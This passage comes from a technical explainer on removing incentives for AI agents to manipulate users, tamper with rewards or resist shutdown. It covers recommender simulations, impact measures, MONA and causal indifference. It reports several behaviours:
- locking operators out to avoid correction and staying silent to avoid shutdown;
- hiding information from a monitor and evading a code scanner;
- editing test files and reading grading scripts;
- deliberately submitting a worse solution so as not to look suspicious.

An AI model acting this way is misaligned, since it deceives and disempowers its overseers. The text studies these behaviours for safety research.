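Evidence about opinions is harder to collect. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly or restore them after an experiment, and people may disagree about which changes are harmful. A platform could compare users who see its recommendations with users who see something else, but a short trial might miss gradual change. People's resistance to older media is only indirect evidence, because a newspaper doesn't choose each reader's front page based on what that person clicked on the day before.

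## Experiments on recommender systems and deception

In Koen Holtman's example of cat and panda posts, a path-specific recommender shows cats, although pandas would get about twice as many clicks over five posts. A system that plans one post ahead would also show cats, since users click on a cat post 50% of the time and on a first panda post 40% of the time. A system that plans two posts ahead would show pandas, because everyone who clicks on the first panda post also clicks on the second. Pandas then get 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 clicks per user, while cats get 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

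The path-specific system leaves users' interests unchanged here only because cats start out more popular. If 51% of users clicked on their first panda post, the system would show pandas, and about half of its users would become panda enthusiasts.

### A simulated recommender

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a larger simulation in which an incentive to change users can appear without anyone intending it. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, and a level of loyalty that determines how often those users visit.

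Showing an article raises the user's interest in its topic by 0.003. The simulation then rescales all the user's interests so that their squares add up to 1, which lowers their interest in everything else. Showing the article also raises the user's loyalty by 0.03 times their interest in the article.

The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the current user will click on. It learns from each visit separately, so this part of the training doesn't reward it for changing what users will want later. The incentive to do that comes from population-based training. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 networks in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate. A network can be accurate because it predicts well or because its users have become easier to predict, and selection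 favours both.

In 20 trials, population-based training made the networks more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster. This extra change appeared only among networks with an accuracy above 60%, and only when the simulated user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

### Removing the incentive

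Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests as the delicate state and loyalty as part of the robust state. They ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps.

The networks still learned by predicting clicks. The path-specific objective changed only the score used for selection, which now measured how well a network's recommendations would do if users had a different set of interests. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing those interests:

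- **Fixed baseline.** Users keep the interests they had at the start.
- **Policy baseline.** Users have the interests they would have developed if a recommender had shown them topics at random. The researchers calculated these by simulating that recommender.
- **State baseline.** Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step, whatever the network shows.

Suppose one network raises its users' interest in sport, so that they click on 40% of its sports posts instead of 30%. Another network gets clicks on 35% of its posts without changing its users' interests. Ordinary selection picks the first network. Selection with a fixed baseline picks the second, because the first network's score falls to 30%.

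All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better. Farquhar and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a graph. Accuracy stayed about the same, so worse recommendations don't explain the lower drift. Loyalty changed as much as before, which the researchers intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

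Because the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users' interests changed, they avoided the estimation problems that a real platform would face.

### Drift without an incentive

The simulated users' interests also drifted when the recommender chose every topic at random and learned nothing, because these users always become more interested in whatever they see. A random recommender has no incentives, so removing an incentive could not have prevented this drift.

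The drift is larger if users keep seeing the same topic. Suppose a user has an interest of 0.8 in sport and 0.6 in science, and no other interests. Under the simulation's rule, 100 sports posts change these numbers to about 0.89 and 0.47. If the posts alternate between sport and science, the numbers become about 0.78 and 0.62.

Farquhar and colleagues measured drift by cosine distance, which is 0 if the balance of a user's interests hasn't changed and grows as the balance moves away from where it started. The distance is about 0.013 after the sports posts and 0.0004 after the alternating ones. It doesn't show whether a user's interests have narrowed or become more even. Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would look like, so they could not compare the results with an ideal.

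An accurate recommender tends to show people their favourite topic repeatedly, so in this simulation better recommendations cause users' interests to drift more. The path-specific objective slows the drift because it no longer favours networks that benefit from that drift. However, each network still learns to show people what they like, so users' interests are not stable. Removing the incentive to change those interests therefore doesn't make the recommender safe.

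The simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives a similar result for recommenders that don't plan ahead. They compared a recommender that maximised only immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. The table shows how much users valued the items they chose, and how much they would have valued those items with the interests they would have developed under a random recommender.

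| | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the interests users developed | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Value under the interests they would have had | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Difference | 3.70 | 8.58 |

The short-sighted recommender gains nothing from changing what users will want later. It more than halved the difference, but the remainder was still substantial.

The amount of drift to expect on a real platform is uncertain. Krueger and colleagues support their rule that exposure increases interest by citing studies in which people who had seen a fake news story were more likely to believe it. But people can believe a story without wanting more like it, and real users may get bored with a topic. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), even large experiments on real platforms have reached opposite conclusions about how recommenders affect users, and some found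 no short-term filter-bubble effects on political attitudes.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a different way to remove the incentive. At every step, each network moves to a different copy of the users. With 20 networks and 20 copies, a network returns to the same users only after 20 steps, and by then selection has taken place. If a network makes its users more predictable, a competing network benefits.

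The first experiment used a simple game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 points and raises its reward at the next step by 1 point. The agent is supposed to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate. Cooperation here is like a recommender system changing its users today to get more clicks tomorrow.

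Agents almost never cooperated under ordinary training, but they often did under population-based training with a large population. With context swapping, an agent that cooperates still loses 0.5 points, but the next agent to use that copy of the game gets the extra point. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

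Context swapping also helped with Q-learning, even without population-based training. Although the algorithm was set to consider only immediate reward, from one starting point it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so the algorithm can overestimate the value of cooperating. With context swapping, none of the runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

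In the recommender simulation, however, Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes caused by population-based training. They think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the users diverge over time, so the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for another.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the effect of context swapping depended on how long training had lasted. At first, the constant changes slowed learning, so the networks were less accurate and caused less drift. A shorter experiment would therefore have made context swapping look successful. Later, experience with many different users acted as regularisation, which kept the networks from fitting one group too closely. Their accuracy improved and drift increased.

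Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted version of a policy baseline. Context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, because each network eventually returns to users it has influenced. The copies also continue to diverge, whereas a proper policy baseline starts again from the current users whenever the agent makes a decision.

### Deception

Designers can also try to remove an incentive to deceive by treating the listener's belief or decision as the delicate state. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. They give graphical criteria for deception and use them to reduce it in reinforcement learning agents and language models. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists path-specific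 objectives as a possible remedy for unethical influence more generally.

This approach caused a difficulty in the signalling game that Sahbane and colleagues tested, because it removed the sender's reason to tell the truth along with its reason to lie. If the three numbers are equally likely, the other player can then do no better than guess, and will be right a third of the time.

Choosing a different baseline wouldn't help. Even if the designers held the bet at what the other player would have chosen after an honest signal, the sender's own signal wouldn't affect its score. A recommender is easier to deal with because it can earn clicks by matching the interests users already have. In the signalling game, the sender can earn points only by influencing the other player's bet.

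### Later tests of related methods

There is very little direct evidence that path-specific objectives work. The recommender results come from one simulation with ten invented user types, and the signalling game is even simpler. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested related methods on a wider range of tasks, but they don't show how path-specific objectives would affect real users.

**Checking new experience.** Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea behind current-RF optimisation to agents that learn with neural networks. Their method checks whether learning from a new experience would make the agent behave worse by its current standards:

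1. The agent receives a reward and compares it with the prediction of a learned reward model. If the two are close, it learns from the experience as usual.
2. If they differ, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It scores the behaviour of both copies using the agent's current reward model and its current estimates of future reward.
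4. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy that used it scores at least as well as the other.

In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds world, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to use the switch. Under the new method, the copy that learns from the +10 reward starts to prefer rocks. The current reward model still gives rocks −1, so it scores this copy lower, and the agent discards the experience.

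Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In all seven, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faulty reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

They also tried freezing the reward model after its initial training and leaving out the check on new experience. This setup, which is close to a fixed baseline, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. In one grid world, the agent learned to exploit the reward. In one run of a robot task, the agent's predicted return rose far above what it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

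The full method's reward model has to start with experience that contains no reward hacking. Without this initial training, the method did no better than ordinary learning. For the grid worlds, the researchers created safe versions without the exploit to provide this experience. Random behaviour was enough for the robot tasks because it rarely triggered the exploit.

In one environment, the agent waters tomatoes and can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers scored its behaviour with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

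Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial model can entrench bad preferences. The agent might see a user's correction as an attempt to change the reward and reject it, much as a TI-considering agent avoids correction.

In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to prepare for later rewards without protecting any particular variable. According to them, the recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from a fixed model of its users is a special case of *MONA* with no reward from the environment.

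In the experiment where a language model wrote tests and then code, the researchers trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with *MONA*, using the same feedback and running each method ten times. The *MONA* models got a lower reward during training, but their code did better on good tests they had not seen. The researchers confirmed these models had tried writing very easy tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

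The result depends on where the approval comes from. In one variation, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the rest of the task. The agent learned to exploit that model, and the multi-step reward hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on its results.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and push two boxes into a hole. In the data released with *MONA*, an ordinary neural-network agent both blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The *MONA* agent never did both, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. But its approval scores were exact values calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended.

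Heath replaced these scores with predictions from simple learned models. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to exploit its reward, so the absence of reward hacking may show only that the agent had not learned enough to do it.

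## Adding protection when accidental influence is harmful

In the recommender simulation, users' interests kept drifting after the researchers removed the incentive to change them. When a delicate state is that fragile, designers also need to guard against accidental influence, most directly by adding a penalty.

### Penalising changes to the delicate state

An impact measure charges the agent for moving *Z* away from its baseline value $\tilde Z$, whatever the reason for the move. The agent maximises the expected value of

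$$U - \lambda\,\delta(Z, \tilde Z),$$

where *U* is its score on the task, *δ* is the distance between the two values, and *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts.

In the earlier example, careful work earns 5 points and never damages the reward code. Fast work earns 6 but has a 30% chance of damaging the code, and rewriting the code earns 100. If the distance is 1 when the code changes and 0 when it doesn't, the expected penalty is *λ* times the chance of a change. Fast work then scores 6 − 0.3*λ*, so careful work scores higher when *λ* is above about 3.3. The table shows the scores when *λ* is 4.

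| Action | Ordinary score minus penalty | Path-specific score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 5 | 5 |
| Fast work | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Rewriting the code | 96 | −4 |

A weight of 4 on the impact measure prevents carelessness but not tampering. To prevent tampering on its own, the impact measure would need a weight above 95, and more if the new code gave more points. When it is combined with a path-specific objective, the weight can be much smaller, because the agent no longer gains from rewriting the code. The designers still have to calculate the penalty outside the code it protects, for example by predicting the chance of damage before the agent acts.

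A weight just large enough for one set of actions may be too small for another. Suppose fast work damaged the code only 10% of the time. With *λ* at 4, it would score 5.6, so the agent would choose it. But the designers count damage as a loss of 50 points, so fast work would be worth only 6 − 5 = 1 to them. Setting *λ* to 50 would fix this, but the designers can choose that value only because the example specifies the loss from damage. Nobody knows the equivalent loss for influence on users' opinions.

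A weight can also be too large. If careful work had even a 0.1% chance of damaging the code, any *λ* above 5,000 would make doing nothing the best choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect penalties usually take inaction as their baseline, so an idle agent incurs no penalty. *RLVP* (2026) shows the extreme case, in which agents trained with penalties for verifiable violations but no reward for the outcome ended with zero task success in every run.

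The distance between *Z* and its baseline is as hard to estimate as the path-specific objective, for the same reason. Carey suggests instead comparing the distribution of *Z* under the agent's policy with its distribution under the baseline policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Two ordinary experiments can supply those distributions. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If a recommender moved a thousand users from left to right and another thousand from right to left, the distribution would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

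### Setting the weight during use

Some impact measures don't require designers to list what is delicate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on one called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let $a_0$ be the baseline action. The penalty is

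$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}.$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 after the baseline action. An action that raises one to 14 and lowers the other to 7 changes them by 4 + 3 = 7 in total, so the agent's penalty is 7/20 of *λ*. Increases count as well as decreases, which discourages the agent from acquiring new abilities. However, an action could change a user's opinions without affecting any of the auxiliary goals, and it would then incur no penalty.

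Overman and Bayati point out that the original method has no principled way to choose *λ*. Their version replaces the $Q_i$ with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts the weight after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, *α* is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and *η* is the step size. If *α* is 0.05 and *η* is 1, a fully harmful step raises *λ* by 0.95 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.05, so the weight holds steady when one step in 20 is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the target if a large enough *λ* makes the agent safe. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

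This method suits harms that are frequent, visible and fairly mild, because *λ* rises only after someone has observed a harmful step. It offers less protection against a single accident that ruins the reward code, especially if the accident also corrupts the record of harm.

### An incentive to defend the baseline

A penalty on *Z* makes the agent's score depend on *Z* again. Carey points out that the agent then has a control incentive on the delicate state, because it gains by keeping *Z* close to the baseline. The incentive can be useful because it gives the agent a reason to make backups and repair damage that a path-specific agent would ignore. But the agent may also resist changes that people want.

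Suppose the baseline is the original reward code, *λ* is 4, and the agent earns 5 points by working carefully. There is a 50% chance that the operators will correct the code, so the expected penalty is 2 and the agent expects 3 points. If it can lock the operators out by giving up 0.5 points, it expects 4.5 and does so. Without the penalty, locking them out would only reduce its score by 0.5 points. The agent resembles those described earlier that avoid correction to preserve their reward function.

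A policy baseline solves part of the problem. If the operators would have made the same correction under the default policy, the baseline is the corrected code, and the agent is penalized for blocking the correction. But if the operators want to correct the code because of something the agent did, the default policy wouldn't have prompted that correction, so the agent still gains by preventing it.

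The two methods therefore differ in what they ask of the designers and in how the agent treats changes it didn't cause:

| | Path-specific objective | Impact measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage by the agent | Agent is indifferent | Agent avoids it if the penalty outweighs the benefit |
| Damage by someone else | Agent is indifferent | Agent may prevent or repair it |
| Legitimate change | Agent allows it | Agent may resist it |
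| What designers must specify | *Z* and its baseline | *Z*, its baseline, a distance and a weight |

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when designers fear that the agent will deliberately manipulate *Z* but they accept drift from other causes. Carey recommends an impact measure when they have a clear idea of how *Z* should behave and want to prevent any departure from it.

Reward code fits the second description fairly well, as long as the baseline includes authorised updates. Users' opinions rarely fit it, so a penalty is hardest to specify for them. They are also among the states that most need a penalty, because their stability is especially doubtful.

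### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

When harmful plans also tend to score well, designers can limit how thoroughly the agent optimises. Carey mentions quantilisation, another of Taylor's proposals, as a possible remedy. In the simplest version, the agent ranks plans from a trusted source by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. No plan can then be more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

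In the earlier model, an agent picks the best of 1,000 plans, of which 1% are harmful. If harmful plans score one standard deviation higher on average, the best plan is harmful 15% of the time, while a random choice from the top 100 is harmful about 4% of the time. If they score two standard deviations higher, choosing randomly from the top 100 lowers the risk from 67% to about 7.5%. The risk from a random choice can't exceed 10%, however closely harm and success are related.

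This protection results in a worse plan. In this model, the chosen plan scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, while the best plan scores a little over 3. *MONA* (Farquhar et al.) also notes that choosing the right cut-off and the right starting distribution of plans is difficult.

### Isolating the reward system

Designers can make accidents less likely without changing the objective. In the example, suppose the operators move the reward code to a computer that the agent's routine commands don't reach, which lowers the chance of damage from 30% to 1%. Fast work is then worth 6 − 0.01 × 50 = 5.5 to them, compared with 5 for careful work. Isolation therefore makes fast work acceptable to the operators, so the agent doesn't have to give it up as it would have under a penalty.

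The earlier distinction between safety and security helps show what each precaution achieves. The first and fourth rows of this table come from Farquhar and colleagues, and the others follow from the same reasoning.

| Precaution | Guards against accidents? | Guards against deliberate action? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a folder's name before deleting it | Yes | No |
| Backups that operators can restore | Yes, if they notice the fault | Only if the agent can't alter the backups or hide the fault |
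| Keeping the code's location secret | No, since a bulk deletion could still hit it | Partly, until the agent finds it |
| A password that the agent doesn't have | Yes | Yes, unless the agent obtains or bypasses it |
| A separate computer | Yes | Yes, unless the agent finds a way to reach it |

The right-hand column matters mainly if training failed to give the agent a path-specific objective.

A related precaution is to restrict what the agent can do, for example by preventing it from permanently deleting files. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues consider this sensible for well-understood settings, such as managing the workload of a data centre. Restricting the agent is harder in general computer use, because there are usually many ways to produce the same result. An agent that can't delete a file may still overwrite it with an empty one.

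Monitoring can backfire if developers also use the monitor's verdicts as rewards. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending malicious code in emails. A scanner catches the code, so the developers train the agent against the scanner, and the agent learns to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

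None of these precautions does much for users' opinions, since a recommender can't do its job without reaching its users.

### Short-horizon training with human approval

Corrupting a reward often takes several steps, with the payoff coming only at the end. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", stops training from rewarding such plans. At each step:

1. The agent takes an action *a* in state *s* and receives an immediate reward $r^I(s,a)$.
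2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help later on and gives an approval reward $r^A(s,a)$. The overseer doesn't wait to see what the action leads to.
3. Training adjusts the policy to maximise $r^I + r^A$ for that step alone.

Any concern for the future therefore has to come from the overseer.

The approval can therefore account for accidents. Suppose the agent has two tasks. Working fast on the first has a 30% chance of ruining the reward code for the second, and the agent can again rewrite the code deliberately. The overseer's approval is the reward they expect from real work on the second task.

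| Action on the first task | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Fast work | 6 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 10.2 |
| Rewriting the code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent works carefully. It gains nothing from rewriting the code because the 100 points would arrive at a later step. But *MONA* prevents accidents only when the overseer foresees them. If the overseer doesn't know that fast work is risky and gives both kinds of work an approval of 6, fast work scores 12 and the agent chooses it.

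**Hidden information in loan decisions.** In another experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

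Over five runs, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while keeping the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, these models' scores fell sharply. The MONA models scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap did not change their scores.

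The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

In the grid world with the camera, a short planning horizon kept the agent from blocking the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

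*MONA* also describes an auction game in which two agents could earn more by taking turns to win at low prices. The agents tried this collusion under ordinary training but didn't settle on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

The loan task was also the one where reward hacking returned when approval depended on a frozen model's decisions. The agent influenced that model through the tone of its text. Even a skilled forecaster can cause a similar problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the text without knowing why the prediction was high. The agent also has a control incentive on the approval, so it may try to make a bad action look good.

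The learned approval that Heath tested was the difference between two models' estimates. One model estimated the chance that an action led to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it led to reward hacking. The experiment covered only the camera world, so it does not replicate the results with language models.

**A limitation of *MONA*.** Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state onward, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. But the agent can't learn a brilliant plan whose value its overseer doesn't recognise. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to leading Go players until the game was over. For this reason, in January 2025 the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, and presented it as preparation for much more capable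 ones.

The designers also have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, because *MONA* does nothing about harm done within one step.

*MONA* also does not guarantee that agents will avoid harmful multi-step plans. The first step of such a plan might happen to earn a high immediate reward, leaving the agent only to exploit the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a reward hack this way is "significantly less dangerous than explicitly optimizing to find" one, because such plans are hard to come across by chance. This is close to assuming stability. The assumption is plausible when the agent has no immediate incentive to take the first step, but less so when careless or intrusive actions also earn the most immediate reward.

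### Shutdown instructions

A shutdown instruction is another variable that designers don't want the agent to influence. Causal indifference, described earlier, protects the instruction by scoring the agent in both a "continue" world and a "shut down" world. Carey and Everitt treat this as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the agent's earlier actions to the instruction.

This version is easier to estimate than most because the designers only need to know what happens when the agent receives each instruction, which they can learn by experiment. They don't have to know what a particular human would have said under a default policy.

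An older method called utility indifference compensates the agent for the reward it loses when someone tells it to shut down. The agent's early actions then maximise reward as if nobody will give that instruction, so, unlike a causally indifferent agent, it may build subagents that it can't stop later.

Carey and Everitt give conditions under which causal indifference makes an agent safe to control:

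- **Obedience:** the agent always shuts down when told to.
- **Vigilance:** the human gives the instruction whenever, given what they know, they should expect shutting down to be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

A large enough penalty for failing to shut down makes the agent obey. Suppose the agent's normal reward always lies between −10 and 10, and every disobedient policy ignores the instruction at least 1% of the time. A penalty of more than 2,000 then lowers a disobedient policy's average reward by more than 20 points, and 20 points is the most it could gain by disobeying. The proof assumes that at least one obedient policy exists. It also assumes that the agent's best policies already ensure vigilance and caution, so it doesn't show that causal indifference produces vigilance or caution.

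Vigilance is the weak point, because the formula gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed. Suppose the agent earns 10 points in the "continue" world, or 9.9 if it pauses to explain a danger in its plan. The explanation might lead the human to shut it down, but the formula sets the instruction independently of what the human knows, so the agent stays silent to keep the extra 0.1 points. It would obey an instruction to shut down, but the human doesn't know one is needed.

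The agent may even manipulate the human as a side effect. In an example by Carey and Everitt, manipulation slightly raises the agent's normal reward and sometimes stops the human from requesting a shutdown they would want. The agent manipulates the human for the extra reward, although it gains nothing from preventing the request. The human's expected utility is −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

Carey describes an algorithm that would close the gap by maximising reward only over policies that satisfy all three conditions. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the human values, and designers who knew that could have the agent maximise it directly. Approximations may help. Attainable utility preservation favours small or reversible effects, which could make an agent safer to switch off. For vigilance, developers could train the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, or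 have AI advisers debate them in front of the human. But the guarantee holds only if the human is vigilant with probability 1, and Carey expects existing methods to fall short of that in some cases.

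## Checking whether a trained system has the incentives in its diagram

The proof that a path-specific objective removes the control incentive on *Z* applies to an agent that is optimal for that objective, in a diagram that shows causes and effects correctly. But the diagram of a trained system may lack an arrow or treat the wrong part of the system as the agent, and the system may have learned to pursue something other than that objective.

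Designers often know which arrows to draw because they chose the agent's inputs and objective themselves, and Carey regards this as the ideal case for using a diagram. Choosing the arrows is harder when other people adapt to the agent. Carey points out that if they observe its policy and respond strategically, incentives may arise that a single-agent diagram would rule out. For example, raters who learn that a model is usually right might check its work less carefully. The designers might not draw an arrow from any single answer to the raters' standards, but the model's policy as a whole would still affect its score through those standards.

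### Which part of the system is the agent

In the earlier Q-learning example, whether the agent has an incentive to control the next state *S′* depends on where designers draw the agent's boundary. Carey credits this example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the agent is the whole system, the diagram contains the path *A* → *S′* → *R*. If the agent is only the function that picks the highest prediction, its utility is the predicted reward $\hat R$, and the only path to it is *A* → $\hat R$.

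Suppose a recommender chooses between an ordinary post and a sensational one. The ordinary post turns 10% of users into compulsive users, and the sensational post turns 80% of them into compulsive users. Compulsive users click on the next post 90% of the time, and other users click 20% of the time. The expected click rates are:

- Ordinary post: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27%
- Sensational post: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 76%

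A well-trained system predicts these rates and shows the sensational post. That post's click rate is higher only because it makes users compulsive, so describing compulsive use as a side effect of choosing the higher rate leaves out why that rate is higher. If the designers changed the site so that the post affected only 5% of users, its click rate would fall to 23.5%. After retraining, the system would show the ordinary post, as would a system that was trying to make users compulsive.

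*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes this argument precise for a similar kind of system. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor tries to choose the action with the highest prediction. The critic does best when its prediction is close to the actual reward. Under the usual path criterion, neither part has an incentive to control the state, because the state doesn't affect the actor's utility and the critic doesn't affect the state. Yet together they steer the state towards high reward.

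To explain this, Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether a simpler model with a single agent makes the same predictions as the detailed one, including predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action *a* leads to state 1 rather than state 0, and let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of reward in the two states. A critic that predicts as well as possible gives action *a* the value

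$$q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1.$$

This is the expected reward, so the actor makes the same choice as a single agent that maximises reward directly. Their Proposition 17 states that the single-agent model is a valid simplification of the actor-critic system, and that its agent responds optimally with reward as its utility. The match holds for any values of $s$ and $r$. The simpler diagram again shows the path from the action through the state to reward.

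The same calculation applies to the Q-learner, with its predictions in place of the critic's. Adding detail to the diagram would not have been enough, because Carey notes that the same variables would still satisfy the path criterion if one drew the Q-function as a second agent that minimises its own prediction error.

Proposition 17 covers a one-step problem in which the critic's predictions always match the current environment. If the designers froze the recommender's predictions after training, it would keep showing the sensational post even after that post stopped making users compulsive. The single-agent model is therefore a better description of a system that is still learning than of a frozen copy. But the frozen copy still behaves in the way that was rewarded during training because it manipulated users.

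Designers therefore have to remove the forbidden effect from what the critic learns to predict, because calling only the actor the agent doesn't remove the incentive. If they trained the critic on click rates with the share of compulsive users held at 10%, it would predict 27% for both posts, and training would not push the actor toward the sensational one.

Parts that share a goal don't always act as one agent. In another example by Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone.

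### What training selects for

Even with a correct diagram, training only adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, so the system may not pursue the objective that produced the scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

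Path-specific training could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers train the diamond-collecting agent with a path-specific objective on a computer where the reward code is write-protected. The agent could learn either to deliver diamonds or to maximise the recorded reward. Both policies deliver the diamond and score 1 in every training episode, so training doesn't favour the intended one. If the developers later give the agent write access, an agent that learned the second policy will rewrite the code.

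The developers could give the agent write access in 1% of training episodes. The path-specific objective scores rewriting at 0, so the reward-seeking policy would average 0.99 instead of 1. Training would only slightly favour the intended policy. A policy that rewrites the code only when its observations show conclusively that training has ended would still score 1.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the process that scores its outputs (its grader) and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification or gain influence later. More varied training data may not remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts the grader gets as much reward as a model that does what its developers want.

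A path-specific score also comes from a program running on a computer. A model that has learned to seek high scores could get one by interfering with that program, even if the objective gives no credit for doing so.

A grader with a blind spot makes the problem worse. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model uses a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, each 1 or 2, to produce a 12-digit answer. The grader checks only the last pair, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers that end in the right pair earn full reward, although only one is correct. Exploiting this flaw is gaming rather than tampering, so a path-specific objective wouldn't prevent it.

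Developers can also try to change what a model learns without changing its reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes flagging unwanted behaviour with a monitor and using those flags to choose which of the model's parameters to update. Keeping the monitor out of the reward is meant to avoid teaching the model to exploit the monitor's weaknesses.

### Evidence from language models

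Language models can learn to tamper with their reward when training allows it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Training rewarded any solution that passed, however the model got it to pass. Højmark and colleagues report that both models learned to edit the test files.

Their review of other evidence includes several systems that developers built for general use:

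- Checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 often looked for and read the grading script. On some evaluations, they did so in up to a third of samples.
- In a test by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.
- Anthropic documented a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
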